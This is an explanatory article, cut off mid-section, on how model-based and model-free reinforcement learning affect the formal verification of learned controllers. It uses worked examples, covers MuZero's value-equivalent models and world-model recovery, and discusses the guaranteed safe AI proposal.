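# Model-based and model-free reinforcement learning, and how each affects the verification of a learned controller

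## Policies, environment models and what verification asks

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a sequence of decisions. The program acts, receives a numerical score (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use it to produce controllers, such as software that keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. Model-based methods learn a function that predicts how the environment will respond, and use the predictions to choose or improve actions. Model-free methods adjust behaviour directly from trial and error, without such a function. This difference matters to anyone who must show that the resulting controller is safe, because most arguments about what a controller will do over time require some description of the thing it controls.

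The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a pole balanced on a cart, the state is four numbers (the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the cart's position and speed), the actions are a push to the left or to the right, the laws of mechanics determine the next state, and the reward is 1 if the pole is still up and 0 otherwise. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that control theorists call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and write x for the state and u for the action.

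A policy is the rule that turns the current observation into an action. It may be a lookup table or a search procedure, but is now usually a neural network. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treat the policy as the core of the agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. When sensors show only part of the state, the policy may need past observations or an internal memory to act well.

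A value function assigns to each state the total reward the controller can expect to collect from there onwards. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. In Murphy's example, with steps of 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.95 corresponds to an effective horizon of about 2 seconds. This matters for verification because learning maximises an average over runs, weighted towards the near future, while a safety requirement usually covers every run and every step. A policy with an excellent average value can still crash from a few starting states, because those crashes may barely lower the average.

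A reinforcement learning agent may also have an environment model, or dynamics model, which is a function that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action.

### Learning without a model

Q-learning is the usual first example of a model-free method. The learner keeps a table with one number Q(x, u) for each pair of state and action. The number estimates the discounted reward that will follow from taking u in x and acting as well as possible afterwards. (For the pole, a designer would first round the four measurements into a finite set of bins.) After each step the learner knows the state x, the action u, the reward r and the state x′ that came next, and it corrects one entry:

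Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + η [ r + γ max Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u) ]

The maximum is over the actions u′ available in x′, and η is the step size. Suppose the table holds 5.0 for pushing left in some state. The pole stays up, so r = 1, and the highest entry for the next state is 6.0. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.4. This is 1.4 above the old entry, so with η = 0.1 the entry rises by 0.14 to 5.14. After many such updates, the policy is to take the action with the highest entry for the current state. The physics of the cart and pole affects each update only through the x′ that occurred, and the finished table does not predict where the cart will go next.

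Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. Here the policy has adjustable parameters θ, typically the weights of a network, and gives a probability π(u | x) for each action. The learner runs the policy and changes θ in the direction that raises the expected total reward J. One would expect that direction to depend on the physics of the plant, since J certainly does. But the probability of a whole run is a product of factors, some from the policy and some from the plant. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and the plant's terms in that sum do not contain θ, so they vanish on differentiation. What is left is

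∇J = E [ G · Σ ∇ log π(u | x) ]

where G is the total reward of a run, the sum covers the steps of the run, and E is the average over runs. In words: make the actions in well-rewarded runs more probable. Murphy points out that these methods provably reach a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning may diverge once an approximation replaces the table. They also cope easily with continuous actions such as a steering angle. The price is noisy estimates and slow learning, which is why many of them train a value function alongside the policy to reduce the noise.

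"Model-free" describes only the learner. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, observe that the transitions fed to a Q-learner may come from a simulator or a real system. A simulator is itself a model, and a verifier may have access to it even though the learner used only its output.

### Two uses of a learned model

Murphy's main reason for learning a model is that trial and error can take a great many interactions, and on real equipment each one takes time and causes wear. The learner records transitions, fits a function that predicts x′ from x and u, and plans with it. In practice, model learning and planning alternate. The partly trained policy determines which data are collected next, and the new data improve the model.

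One use of the model is to generate practice data. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) calls this background planning. The learner trains on imagined transitions as if they had happened, and it can use exactly the update described above. In teaching slides on planning, Sutton and Barto (2022) describe a method that picks a state and an action at random, draws a reward and a next state from the model, and applies the Q-learning correction to the result. This happens well before the controller needs an action, and it improves the estimates for many states besides the current one. The result is an ordinary table or network that can run without the model.

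The other use of a model is to plan while the controller is running. The controller uses the model to simulate different actions from the current state, compares the predicted outcomes, acts, and usually discards the estimates. In model predictive control (MPC), a long-established form of this, the controller optimises a short sequence of actions through the model, applies only the first, observes the plant's new state, and optimises again. The model is then part of the running controller, and a verifier has to reason about an optimisation that is repeated at every step.

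In both uses, planning takes a policy and returns one that is better according to the model but may not be better on the plant. Where the model is wrong, the optimiser may find a plan that looks good only because of the model's error.

### What a verification claim contains

Verifying a controller means establishing that a system has a property under certain assumptions. The system may be the policy alone, as in the claim "the network never commands full speed when the sensor reads less than two metres". It may also be the closed loop, in which the controller and plant act on each other over time, as in the claim "the robot never hits the wall".

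Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) organise the field partly around this difference in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. A step-wise check looks for an input in a given region that produces a forbidden output. Existing tools for neural networks can do this without a model of the environment. A multi-step check looks for any run from a permitted starting state that reaches an unsafe state. Solving this as a reachability problem requires dynamics that are known or can be approximated conservatively. A policy that passes every step-wise check may still fail the multi-step one, because small errors can accumulate over a long run.

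Fulton and Platzer write closed-loop claims in a notation that puts the parts on display:

init → [ (ctrl; plant)* ] safe

If the state satisfies "init", then after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the plant evolves, it satisfies "safe". The bracketed program is the system, "safe" is the property, and "init" is an explicit assumption. A second assumption, easier to miss, is that the physical system follows the differential equations that make up "plant". One example is a car on a straight line that can either accelerate or coast. Under the equations, a speed that starts at zero or above never becomes negative, but this holds for a particular car only if no hill or headwind pushes it backwards. The safety theorem for learning controllers states the second assumption as a formal condition: whenever the controller picks an action the verified design allows, the actual next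 state must be one that the equations allow.

They also tested what happens when that condition fails. In a simulated adaptive cruise control, they restricted a Q-learner to actions that the proof permitted, trained it for 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 steps, and ran each trained policy from 12,848 starting states. When the simulator matched the equations, no policy crashed from any starting state, as the proof guaranteed. They then made the simulator shift the gap between the cars by two units with 5 percent probability. The guarantee no longer applied, and the three policies crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states. Ordinary Q-learning crashed from more than 10,000 in either setting, so the restriction still helped, though plain Q-learning on a coarse grid is a weak baseline.

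People use "guarantee" for different kinds of support. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow. A verification method is sound if every property it declares proved is true of the system analysed. A sound method can still fail to prove a true property, often because it works with an over-approximation, a computed set that contains the true set and may be larger.

To gather statistical evidence, the tester instead runs the closed loop many times and concludes, with a stated confidence, that the probability of failure is below some figure. This requires no equations for the plant, but the test runs must resemble operation, and a bound on the failure rate does not show that failure is impossible. Marzari and colleagues present probabilistic methods largely as a compromise, made because worst-case analysis becomes intractable for large networks and long horizons.

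Runtime enforcement both changes the system and supports a claim about it. A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any it cannot show to be safe. The claim then applies to the policy and filter together, and can hold even if the policy itself is poor. The filter must also be justified, often using a model. Fulton and Platzer therefore add a monitor that compares each observed transition with the model's equations and detects when they disagree. The monitor detects a disagreement only after it has occurred, and from that point the original proof no longer covers what the controller does.

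### Whether a learned model makes verification easier

A common view is that model-based learning yields controllers that are easier to verify, because closed-loop proofs need a description of the plant and a model-based learner produces one. Engineers can also compare that model's predictions with recorded data. A model-free learner produces a policy and perhaps a value function. The value function reduces the future to a single expected score, which does not show which states the plant will pass through.

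A proof about a learned model may not hold for the plant. The learner fitted the model to data from its own policies, and a model that is accurate on average can still have large errors in the rare states where safety is at stake. A verifier can also take a model from textbook physics or separate measurements, which works just as well for a model-free policy. Defenders of learned models can answer that hand-written models are wrong too, and that a learned model with a reliable error estimate may be the best description available for a plant nobody can write equations for. Marzari and colleagues count mismatch between assumed and real dynamics among the field's open problems. They also leave open whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, the closed loop or a whole set of possible environments. The disagreement is hard to settle in general because it depends so much on how large the model's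 error is and what else the verifier knows.

### A plant with one state variable

A very small plant makes the disagreement concrete. Its state is a single number x, say the scaled deviation of a machine from its set point, and it evolves by

x′ = a x + u

where the factor a depends on the load and can lie anywhere between 1.0 and 1.2. The safety limit is |x| ≤ 1, and the action u must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Left alone, the plant tends to drift away. From x = 0.5 with no action it crosses the limit after four steps if a = 1.2 and after eight if a = 1.1, and it stays where it is if a = 1.0.

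A model-based learner records transitions, computes (x′ − u)/x for each, and estimates that a = 1.1. Its model predicts 1.1x + u, so the error of one prediction is |a − 1.1| · |x|, which is at most 0.1 as long as x is within the limit. That bound depends on knowing the range of the plant's parameter a, which the estimate 1.1 does not provide.

Now suppose that this learner adopts the gentle policy u = −0.15x. In the model, where a = 1.1, each step multiplies x by 0.95, and you can prove in one line that a state within the limit stays within it. On the plant under its heaviest load, the multiplier is 1.05, so x = 1 goes to 1.05 in a single step. The proof is correct for the model, but it doesn't apply to the plant.

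A model-free learner on the same plant delivers only the policy u = −0.4x. A verifier can confirm from the formula alone that within the safety limit the action never exceeds 0.4 in size, which the actuator can supply. Whether x stays within the limit also depends on the plant. On a plant with a = 1.5, the same policy would take x from 1 to 1.1, outside the limit. The claim to be verified must therefore state all three parts: the system is the plant with u = −0.4x in the loop, the property is |x| ≤ 1 at every step, and the assumptions are that x starts within the limit and that a lies between 1.0 and 1.2.

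## Finding out what the delivered controller contains

In the one-variable example, each learner produced a formula short enough to read. A supplier usually delivers files of network weights with some code around them, and calls the result "model-based" or "model-free". That label describes how the controller was trained, but a verifier needs to know whether the delivery includes a function that predicts the next state, whether that function runs during operation, and whether its predictions correspond to anything measurable on the plant.

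Knowing whether a controller was learned with a model-based or model-free method does give some information about the guarantees it can have. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) compare families of learning methods by the closed-loop guarantees each can support. For model-free reinforcement learning they enter "none intrinsic". For model-based learning they list safety filters, and Lyapunov and barrier functions, though somebody still has to construct the arguments that use them. Lyapunov and barrier functions are functions of the state, and checking that they have certain properties proves that the closed loop is stable or safe.

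"World model" is an even looser label. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *World Model for Robot Learning* that recent work on robots applies the term to latent dynamics models, video predictors and even predictive structure hidden inside a large policy. They require a world model to predict how the robot's actions change the future. This is a sensible minimum for a verifier too, because a video generator that produces a believable future whatever the robot does cannot show the effects of the controller's actions.

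### Four kinds of delivery

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are two widely used model-free algorithms. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how much one update can change the policy. SAC trains a policy alongside networks that estimate Q-values, and adds a reward bonus for varied actions. With both, only the policy network runs in operation. The verifier should also ask for the code around it, especially the constants that rescale sensor readings and the limits on the output. Both algorithms train policies that output probabilities over actions, so the supplier must also state whether the controller takes the central action or draws one at random. With this information, the verifier can settle step-wise questions, such as whether any reading below two metres can produce full speed.

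Many model-free policies learn in a simulator that engineers wrote by hand. If the supplier provides the simulator's source code, with equations in physical units, a model-free controller may come with a better model than a model-based one.

Other algorithms train the policy on data from a learned model. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO) fits several networks to recorded transitions, uses them to simulate short runs that start from recorded states, and trains a policy on the results with SAC. The finished policy has the same format as one that SAC trained directly on the plant, so a verifier who receives only that file cannot tell which way it was trained. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Dreamer algorithms compute the policy exclusively from synthetic data. In DreamerV3 and its successor Dreamer 4, the policy reads latent states,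 which are features that the world model computes from the sensor data, so part of the world model must run in operation even though the controller no longer simulates futures. A verifier who checks only the final policy layers learns which latent states lead to which actions, but still has to connect latent states to sensor readings.

The rest of the learned model is left over after training and is worth requesting, since the verifier can run the policy inside it and look for unsafe states. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents should learn world models suited to formal analysis from the start. The paper is a research agenda, and it also warns about current models. If a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor, its model may predict that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the training data contained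 none of the forklift traffic there.

In a third group of algorithms, the controller runs the learned model at every step. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) trains several networks to predict the next state with a measure of uncertainty. It uses them for MPC, comparing many candidate action sequences, and has no policy network. TD-MPC2 plans in a similar way but predicts latent states. It also has a policy network that suggests plans and a value network that estimates the reward beyond the planning horizon. For both, the verifier needs the optimiser and its settings as well as the networks, since a different horizon or number of candidates can change the action. The verifier can easily check what the model predicts for a given plan, but checking whether any state in a region leads to a forbidden action is harder than for a policy network, because the action comes from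 a search that usually involves random sampling.

MuZero also plans as it runs, but its model is not trained to predict observations. One network encodes the current observation as a latent state, a second predicts the next latent state and the reward for a given action, and a third predicts a value and a policy from a latent state. A tree search uses all three to simulate many branching action sequences, favouring actions that are likely under the predicted policy. It then chooses an action according to how often it visited each one. During training, as He and colleagues describe, the learner runs the model forward for a few steps from a recorded state and compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with the rewards that followed and with the results of the search.

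| Delivery | What runs in operation | What else to request | What the files can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained without a learned model (PPO, SAC) | Policy network, input and output scaling | Simulator source and settings | Which actions follow from which sensor readings; with the simulator, what happens over time in the simulator |
| Policy trained in a learned model (MBPO, DreamerV3, Dreamer 4) | Policy network; for Dreamer, also the part of the world model that computes its inputs | The rest of the learned model and its training data | Which actions follow from which readings; what happens over time in the learned model |
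| Planner with a learned model (PETS, TD-MPC2) | Model, optimiser, settings; for TD-MPC2, also encoder, policy and value networks | Training data, random seeds | What the model predicts for a plan (in physical units only for PETS); which action follows from one given state |
| Planner with a value-predicting model (MuZero) | Encoding, dynamics and prediction networks, tree search | Recorded runs, with observations | Which reward, value and policy the model predicts; which action follows from one given observation |

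### Models that agree on value and disagree on states

The MuZero row of the table needs more explanation, because it looks as if the verifier has received exactly what a closed-loop analysis requires: a function from state and action to next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the theory behind such models. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, they consider the one-step update

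T[v](x) = E [ r(x, u) + γ v(x′) ]

where the policy chooses u and the model supplies r and x′. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a warehouse robot drives forward past an obstacle, drifting left on the plant but right in the model. The goal is equally far from both sides, so v is 6.0 on each. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the update is 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.4 in both cases. The model has no fault for planning towards the goal. But if the reward ignores a restricted zone on the left, a verifier can prove that the robot in the model never enters the zone, while the real robot does.

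Grimm and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage. A network of limited size can represent the environment only roughly, and they argue that it should use its capacity for what planning will use. They also show that the usual approach, which fits the observed transitions as closely as possible, can miss a value-equivalent model even when the learner could represent one. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also describes such models' ability to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task as a benefit. Those aspects may include a safety requirement that nobody wrote into the reward.

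The freedom shrinks as the sets grow. A function that gives different numbers to the left and right sides would expose the faulty model above. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model remains, or no model if the learner cannot represent the true one. Ruling out every other model can take many functions. For a plant with 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 39,600 free dimensions. Under Grimm and colleagues' bound, up to 36,000 of these dimensions can remain free after a model has matched ten independent functions under policies that cover every action.

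### What MuZero's model predicts in practice

A value-equivalent model may still represent states accurately, so finding out what MuZero learns takes experiments. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained it on MountainCar, a task whose state is a car's position and velocity, using a latent state of four numbers. The encodings of real observations preserved much of the layout of positions and velocities, although training had used only rewards. For one successful run, they then computed the latent states both by encoding every observation and by encoding only the first and predicting the rest with the dynamics network. The two paths diverged, and the predicted one occupied a different region of the latent space. They saw this repeatedly, and point out that no term in MuZero's training loss forces the paths to agree.

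A verification check on latent states can therefore pass while the plant is in an unsafe state. Suppose a verifier encodes observations of known unsafe situations, marks out the region of latent space where they fall, and checks that the model never enters it. The model's predicted latent states for unsafe situations may fall outside that region, so the check would miss them.

Adding a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into observations, makes the predictions readable. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder on Go, Gomoku and three Atari video games. The decoded Go and Gomoku boards were accurate for the first few predicted steps but blurred by about the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Pong blurred or disappeared, and predictions stayed close to the real run only for about the five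 steps that training had covered. The agents still played well, which Guei and colleagues attribute to the search compensating for errors in the model. A standard MuZero delivery offers a verifier less than this, because it is trained without the decoder and without the extra loss used for Atari to pull predicted and encoded states together.

He and colleagues tested whether the model at least predicts reward well, which is what MuZero trains it to do. They used 30 agents each for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander (a simulated landing task) and 20 for the Atari game Breakout. For the controller's own behaviour, the error in predicted total reward was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily as they extended the horizon to the five or ten steps used in training. They then tested all action sequences of a fixed length, eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the others. The error tended to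 be larger for sequences the controller was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also inaccurate for the policies that the same agent had later, clearly in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and less so in Breakout.

In a further test, the tree search explored without the suggested policy. It could find good actions when it used the true environment as its model, but with MuZero's learned model it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and did much worse in Cart Pole than with the true model. The suggested policy normally keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the learned model is more accurate.

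The model is therefore least reliable when a verifier uses it to predict what would happen if a safety filter replaced the controller's action, or if the supplier sent an updated policy and kept the old model. He and colleagues caution that their results do not carry over directly to methods that train the model with additional losses, which would include TD-MPC2.

### Planning inside a network without an explicit model

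The absence of a model file may also be misleading, because a controller trained without a model may still have learned to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) looked for planning inside a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so the player has to think ahead. The agent's network has three recurrent layers, each with a memory laid out like the board, and it updates them three times before each move.

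The experimenters first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers stored at that square in one layer. The probes did far better than similar ones given the raw board, so the network had already computed something about its own future moves and their effect on the boxes. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions improved over the 15 additional updates, as one would expect if the network was refining a plan.

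A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so they also changed the network's internal activity. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never steps here" at the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, against 28 to 34 percent with patterns from random probes. In 200 other levels they tried to redirect a box in the same way, which worked in 56 to 81 percent of attempts, against 4 to 32 percent with random probes. The random results varied widely between probes, but the gap is large enough to show that these representations influence what the agent does.

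The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests mostly on examples in which a decoded route changes after it runs into an obstacle. The network's layout also matches the puzzle unusually well. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

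A verifier could use such probes to see where the agent is heading before it gets there, and perhaps to raise an alarm. The probes predict only what will happen if the agent follows its current plan, so they do not provide an environment model. A closed-loop proof needs the next state for every action the controller might take in every state it might reach.

### Recovering a model from behaviour

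*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a world model can be recovered from some agents. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities stay fixed. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal as input. A goal may have up to n stages, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and may offer alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable.

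The method is to offer the agent bets. To find the probability P that action u in state x leads to x′, one gives it a goal of this form: go to x, take u, return to x and repeat, say, 100 times, so that x′ follows either at most r times or more than r times. The agent has to choose which alternative to pursue, and its actions reveal the choice. When r is small, "more than r" is the better bet, and when r is large, "at most r" is. If the choice flips near r = 30, then P is about 0.3. The procedure needs only the agent's answers to such goals, so it works even when the supplier keeps the network weights secret. The error of the resulting estimate P̂ satisfies

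|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

so it shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. For n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.075.

Richens and colleagues also ran a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed some goals entirely, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the longest goal length at which the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny.

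The paper concludes that there is no model-free path to general agents, and suggests that extracted models could help people oversee agents that know more about their environment than the overseers do. The theorem does not apply to most controllers that reach a verifier. For example, a PPO policy that keeps a pole upright takes no goal as input, so a verifier cannot offer it the bets used to extract a model. A second theorem in the same paper shows that the policy of an agent competent only at goals about the very next state need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

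Even where the theorem applies, the bound is weak for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, an estimate of zero is compatible with a true probability of about 2 percent. Lowering that to one in a thousand would require an agent competent at goals of about 2,200 stages. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn low-probability transitions, but those are often the ones that matter in safety work. The size of the state space is another obstacle. Dividing each of the pole's four state variables into 20 bins gives 160,000 states and, with two actions, about 51 billion combinations of state, action and next state, although most are impossible.

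Someone also has to establish δ. Test runs on the plant can do this, because an agent that succeeds in a fraction p of attempts at a goal falls short of the best achievable success rate by at most 1 − p. But those runs consist of repeatedly taking u in x, so the tester could simply count how often x′ follows.

A recovered model is more useful for comparison with the engineers' own equations. If the two disagree in some state, either the agent or the engineers have misunderstood the plant there, and a few targeted tests can show which. The theorem does not show whether the agent uses the model to choose its actions, so a verifier must still analyse the policy itself to find out what the controller will do.

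## Choosing a model to check against and bounding its error

A verifier can take the model for a closed-loop proof from the physics of the plant, from an engineering simulator, or from the controller itself if it has a learned model. The verifier can also collect data and fit a new model just for the check.

People can see the assumptions in equations from physics. An engineer can read the equations for a car, notice that they leave out wind, and often replace the missing effect with a range, like the load factor between 1.0 and 1.2 in the one-variable plant. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that engineers already write such models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. They expect hand-written models to give the best understanding of what a proof assumes and where it stops applying, but doubt that anyone can write one for human users,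 an economy or an ecosystem.

Simulators such as MuJoCo and Gazebo include contact forces, sensor noise and actuator delays, so they are usually closer to the plant than simple equations are. But most proof tools need formulas, and a simulator is a program. A common compromise is to prove the property for simple equations plus an error allowance, and to use the simulator to find how large the allowance must be.

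The controller's own learned model takes no extra work to build, and it is most accurate in the states the controller visited often during training. A model that the verifier fits separately can predict physical quantities such as position and speed, include variables that don't affect the reward, and use data from the states where safety is in doubt.

Anyone fitting a model should check how the data were collected. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, warns that a model trained on records of a plant under an existing controller will generally mispredict the effects of actions that controller does not usually take. Suppose the one-variable plant has a = 1.1 and every record comes from the policy u = −0.4x, so each next state is 0.7x. A learner that fits x′ = ax + bu can match the records perfectly with a = 1.1 and b = 1, which is correct, or with a = 0.7 and b = 0, which wrongly predicts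 that the plant settles without control. Further data from the same policy would fit both models equally well, so the learner needs a few records with actions that depart from that policy to tell them apart.

### When one model does both jobs

Checking a controller against the same model it learned from is much less useful than checking it against a separate one. The gentle policy u = −0.15x passes in its learner's own model because the learner and the verifier rely on the same wrong estimate. A verifier who measured the plant separately under heavy load would have found a = 1.2 and rejected the policy.

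Dalrymple and colleagues cite a rule from safety engineering: if two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/n². If a model has a one in twenty chance of missing some hazard, two independent models both miss it one time in 400, but a single model that does both jobs misses it one time in twenty. Independence depends on the data as much as on the code. Two networks with different architectures will both fail to model forklifts if they are trained on the same logs from a warehouse that had none.

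Checking a controller against its own model still has some use, because a failure there is informative. If the controller reaches an unsafe state even in the model it was optimised for, that failure needs to be explained before anyone tests the controller elsewhere. Passing is much less informative, even if the model's predictions are highly accurate. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that accuracy alone cannot establish safety, since errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the model learns from the results.

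### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues include a separate model in a general proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", which they intend for AI systems far more capable than present robot controllers. A world model, which can be learned or written by hand as equations, describes how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The guarantee does not depend on how engineers trained the system, so a model-free policy can be verified in the same way as any other.

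"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded. Level 0 has no model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and the learned model in a PETS controller would fall here. Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking whether it assigns enough probability to known scientific models. At level 3, domain experts have fully audited the causal models, and at level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. One system may mix levels, with a strong model for its sensors and a weaker one for the people around it.

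One suggestion is to model people nondeterministically, which means the model gives a set of possible behaviours without probabilities and the verifier must check all of them. A model of a pedestrian might allow any direction and any speed up to three metres per second. This predicts a given pedestrian's movements poorly, but it may be enough to prove that a slow robot can always stop in time.

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate model of an open environment, one whose contents the engineers cannot list in advance. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, which physical systems only resemble. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but the proof covered internal faults in the code, not the landing. Dickson argues that a model would have to simulate a human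 body for years to predict whether a new virus would harm people. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. On this view, proofs will at best cover rough approximations of real behaviour over short periods. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that checking against a world model moves the problem, since somebody must then show that the model matches the world, and would prefer to list and analyse threats directly.

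Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this and answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument seems weak as support for verification, because an AI system may predict well with a model that nobody can read, let alone prove sound.

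*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a co-author's reply, emphasises that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly place an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value. The proof needs a sound over-approximation, a model whose permitted behaviours include everything the real system does. The reply adds that engineers can verify a system for a short period, compare observations with the model in operation, and switch to a simpler backup controller when the two disagree. Its example of a successful abstraction is a table-tennis robot whose designers simulated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but the reply acknowledges that the simulation has no certified error bound.

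The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that a guarantee concerns a model. The open question is whether anyone can show that the over-approximation contains the real behaviour while keeping it narrow enough to be useful. For a cooling plant or a drone in a cage, engineers can measure ranges and defend them, and Dickson's examples from biology have little bearing on that. This is harder for a robot on a public street, because a model that permits everything pedestrians, dogs and cyclists might do may be so broad that only a controller that keeps the robot parked can pass.

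Safeguarded AI, the best-known programme built on the proposal, has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the workflow because Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, the current director, explains in the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (revised May 2026), that £18 million went to mathematical tools instead. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper", a verified check through which powerful AI would have to act, is less likely than before. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and it ends in 2027.

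These were strategic decisions, made because AI was progressing faster than expected, and they do not show that adequate world models are unobtainable. The programme still funds theory for modelling systems that mix software, physics and neural networks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but calls them challenging to construct. Dalrymple warned in January 2026 that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), which relays an interview with The Guardian.

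### How error accumulates

Whether a model's error is small enough depends on what happens to it over many steps. In the one-variable plant, let x be the true state and z the model's forecast, and suppose both start from the same value and receive the same planned actions. The plant follows x′ = ax + u and the model follows z′ = 1.1z + u. Subtracting one from the other gives

x′ − z′ = 1.1 (x − z) + (a − 1.1) x

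The last term is the error added at this step, which is at most 0.1 in size as long as |x| ≤ 1. The first term is the error carried over from earlier steps, which the model's dynamics enlarge by ten percent. In the worst case, the size of the error follows e′ = 1.1e + 0.1. Starting from zero, it grows to 0.1, 0.21 and 0.331 over the first three steps. After n steps it is 1.1ⁿ − 1, or about 1.6 after ten.

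The error could exceed even 1.6. By the eighth step it can reach 1.14, so the plant may have left the region |x| ≤ 1 even if the forecast is exactly zero. Outside that region, the error added at each step may exceed 0.1, so the recursion is no longer justified. A long forecast with a fixed plan can therefore fail both because the error grows and because that growth can invalidate the error bound.

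With the policy u = −0.4x in the loop, the controller reacts to the state it observes. The plant then follows x′ = (a − 0.4)x and the model follows z′ = 0.7z, so the same subtraction gives e′ = 0.7e + 0.1. Each step now removes 30 percent of the old error and adds 0.1. These amounts are equal at e = 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, so an error that starts at zero always stays below 1/3.

This bound also assumes that |x| never exceeds 1, but here the verifier can prove that first. From any state within the limit, the next state is at most 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 in size, so the plant stays within it. The bound of 1/3 is loose, since computing both runs directly from x = 1 for every permitted load gives a largest gap of about 0.17.

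Feedback alone does not guarantee this result. Under the gentle policy the recursion is e′ = 0.95e + 0.1, which tends to 2, and the plant can leave the limit in a single step. The model's loop is stable, but its margin is too small to cover the model's error. In this example, a verifier can use a less accurate model if the policy is more strongly stabilising.

### Random plants and the simulation lemma

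For a random plant, the model gives probabilities for the next state. A convenient measure of its error is the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and under the plant. Suppose this distance is at most ε = 0.001 in every state the loop can enter.

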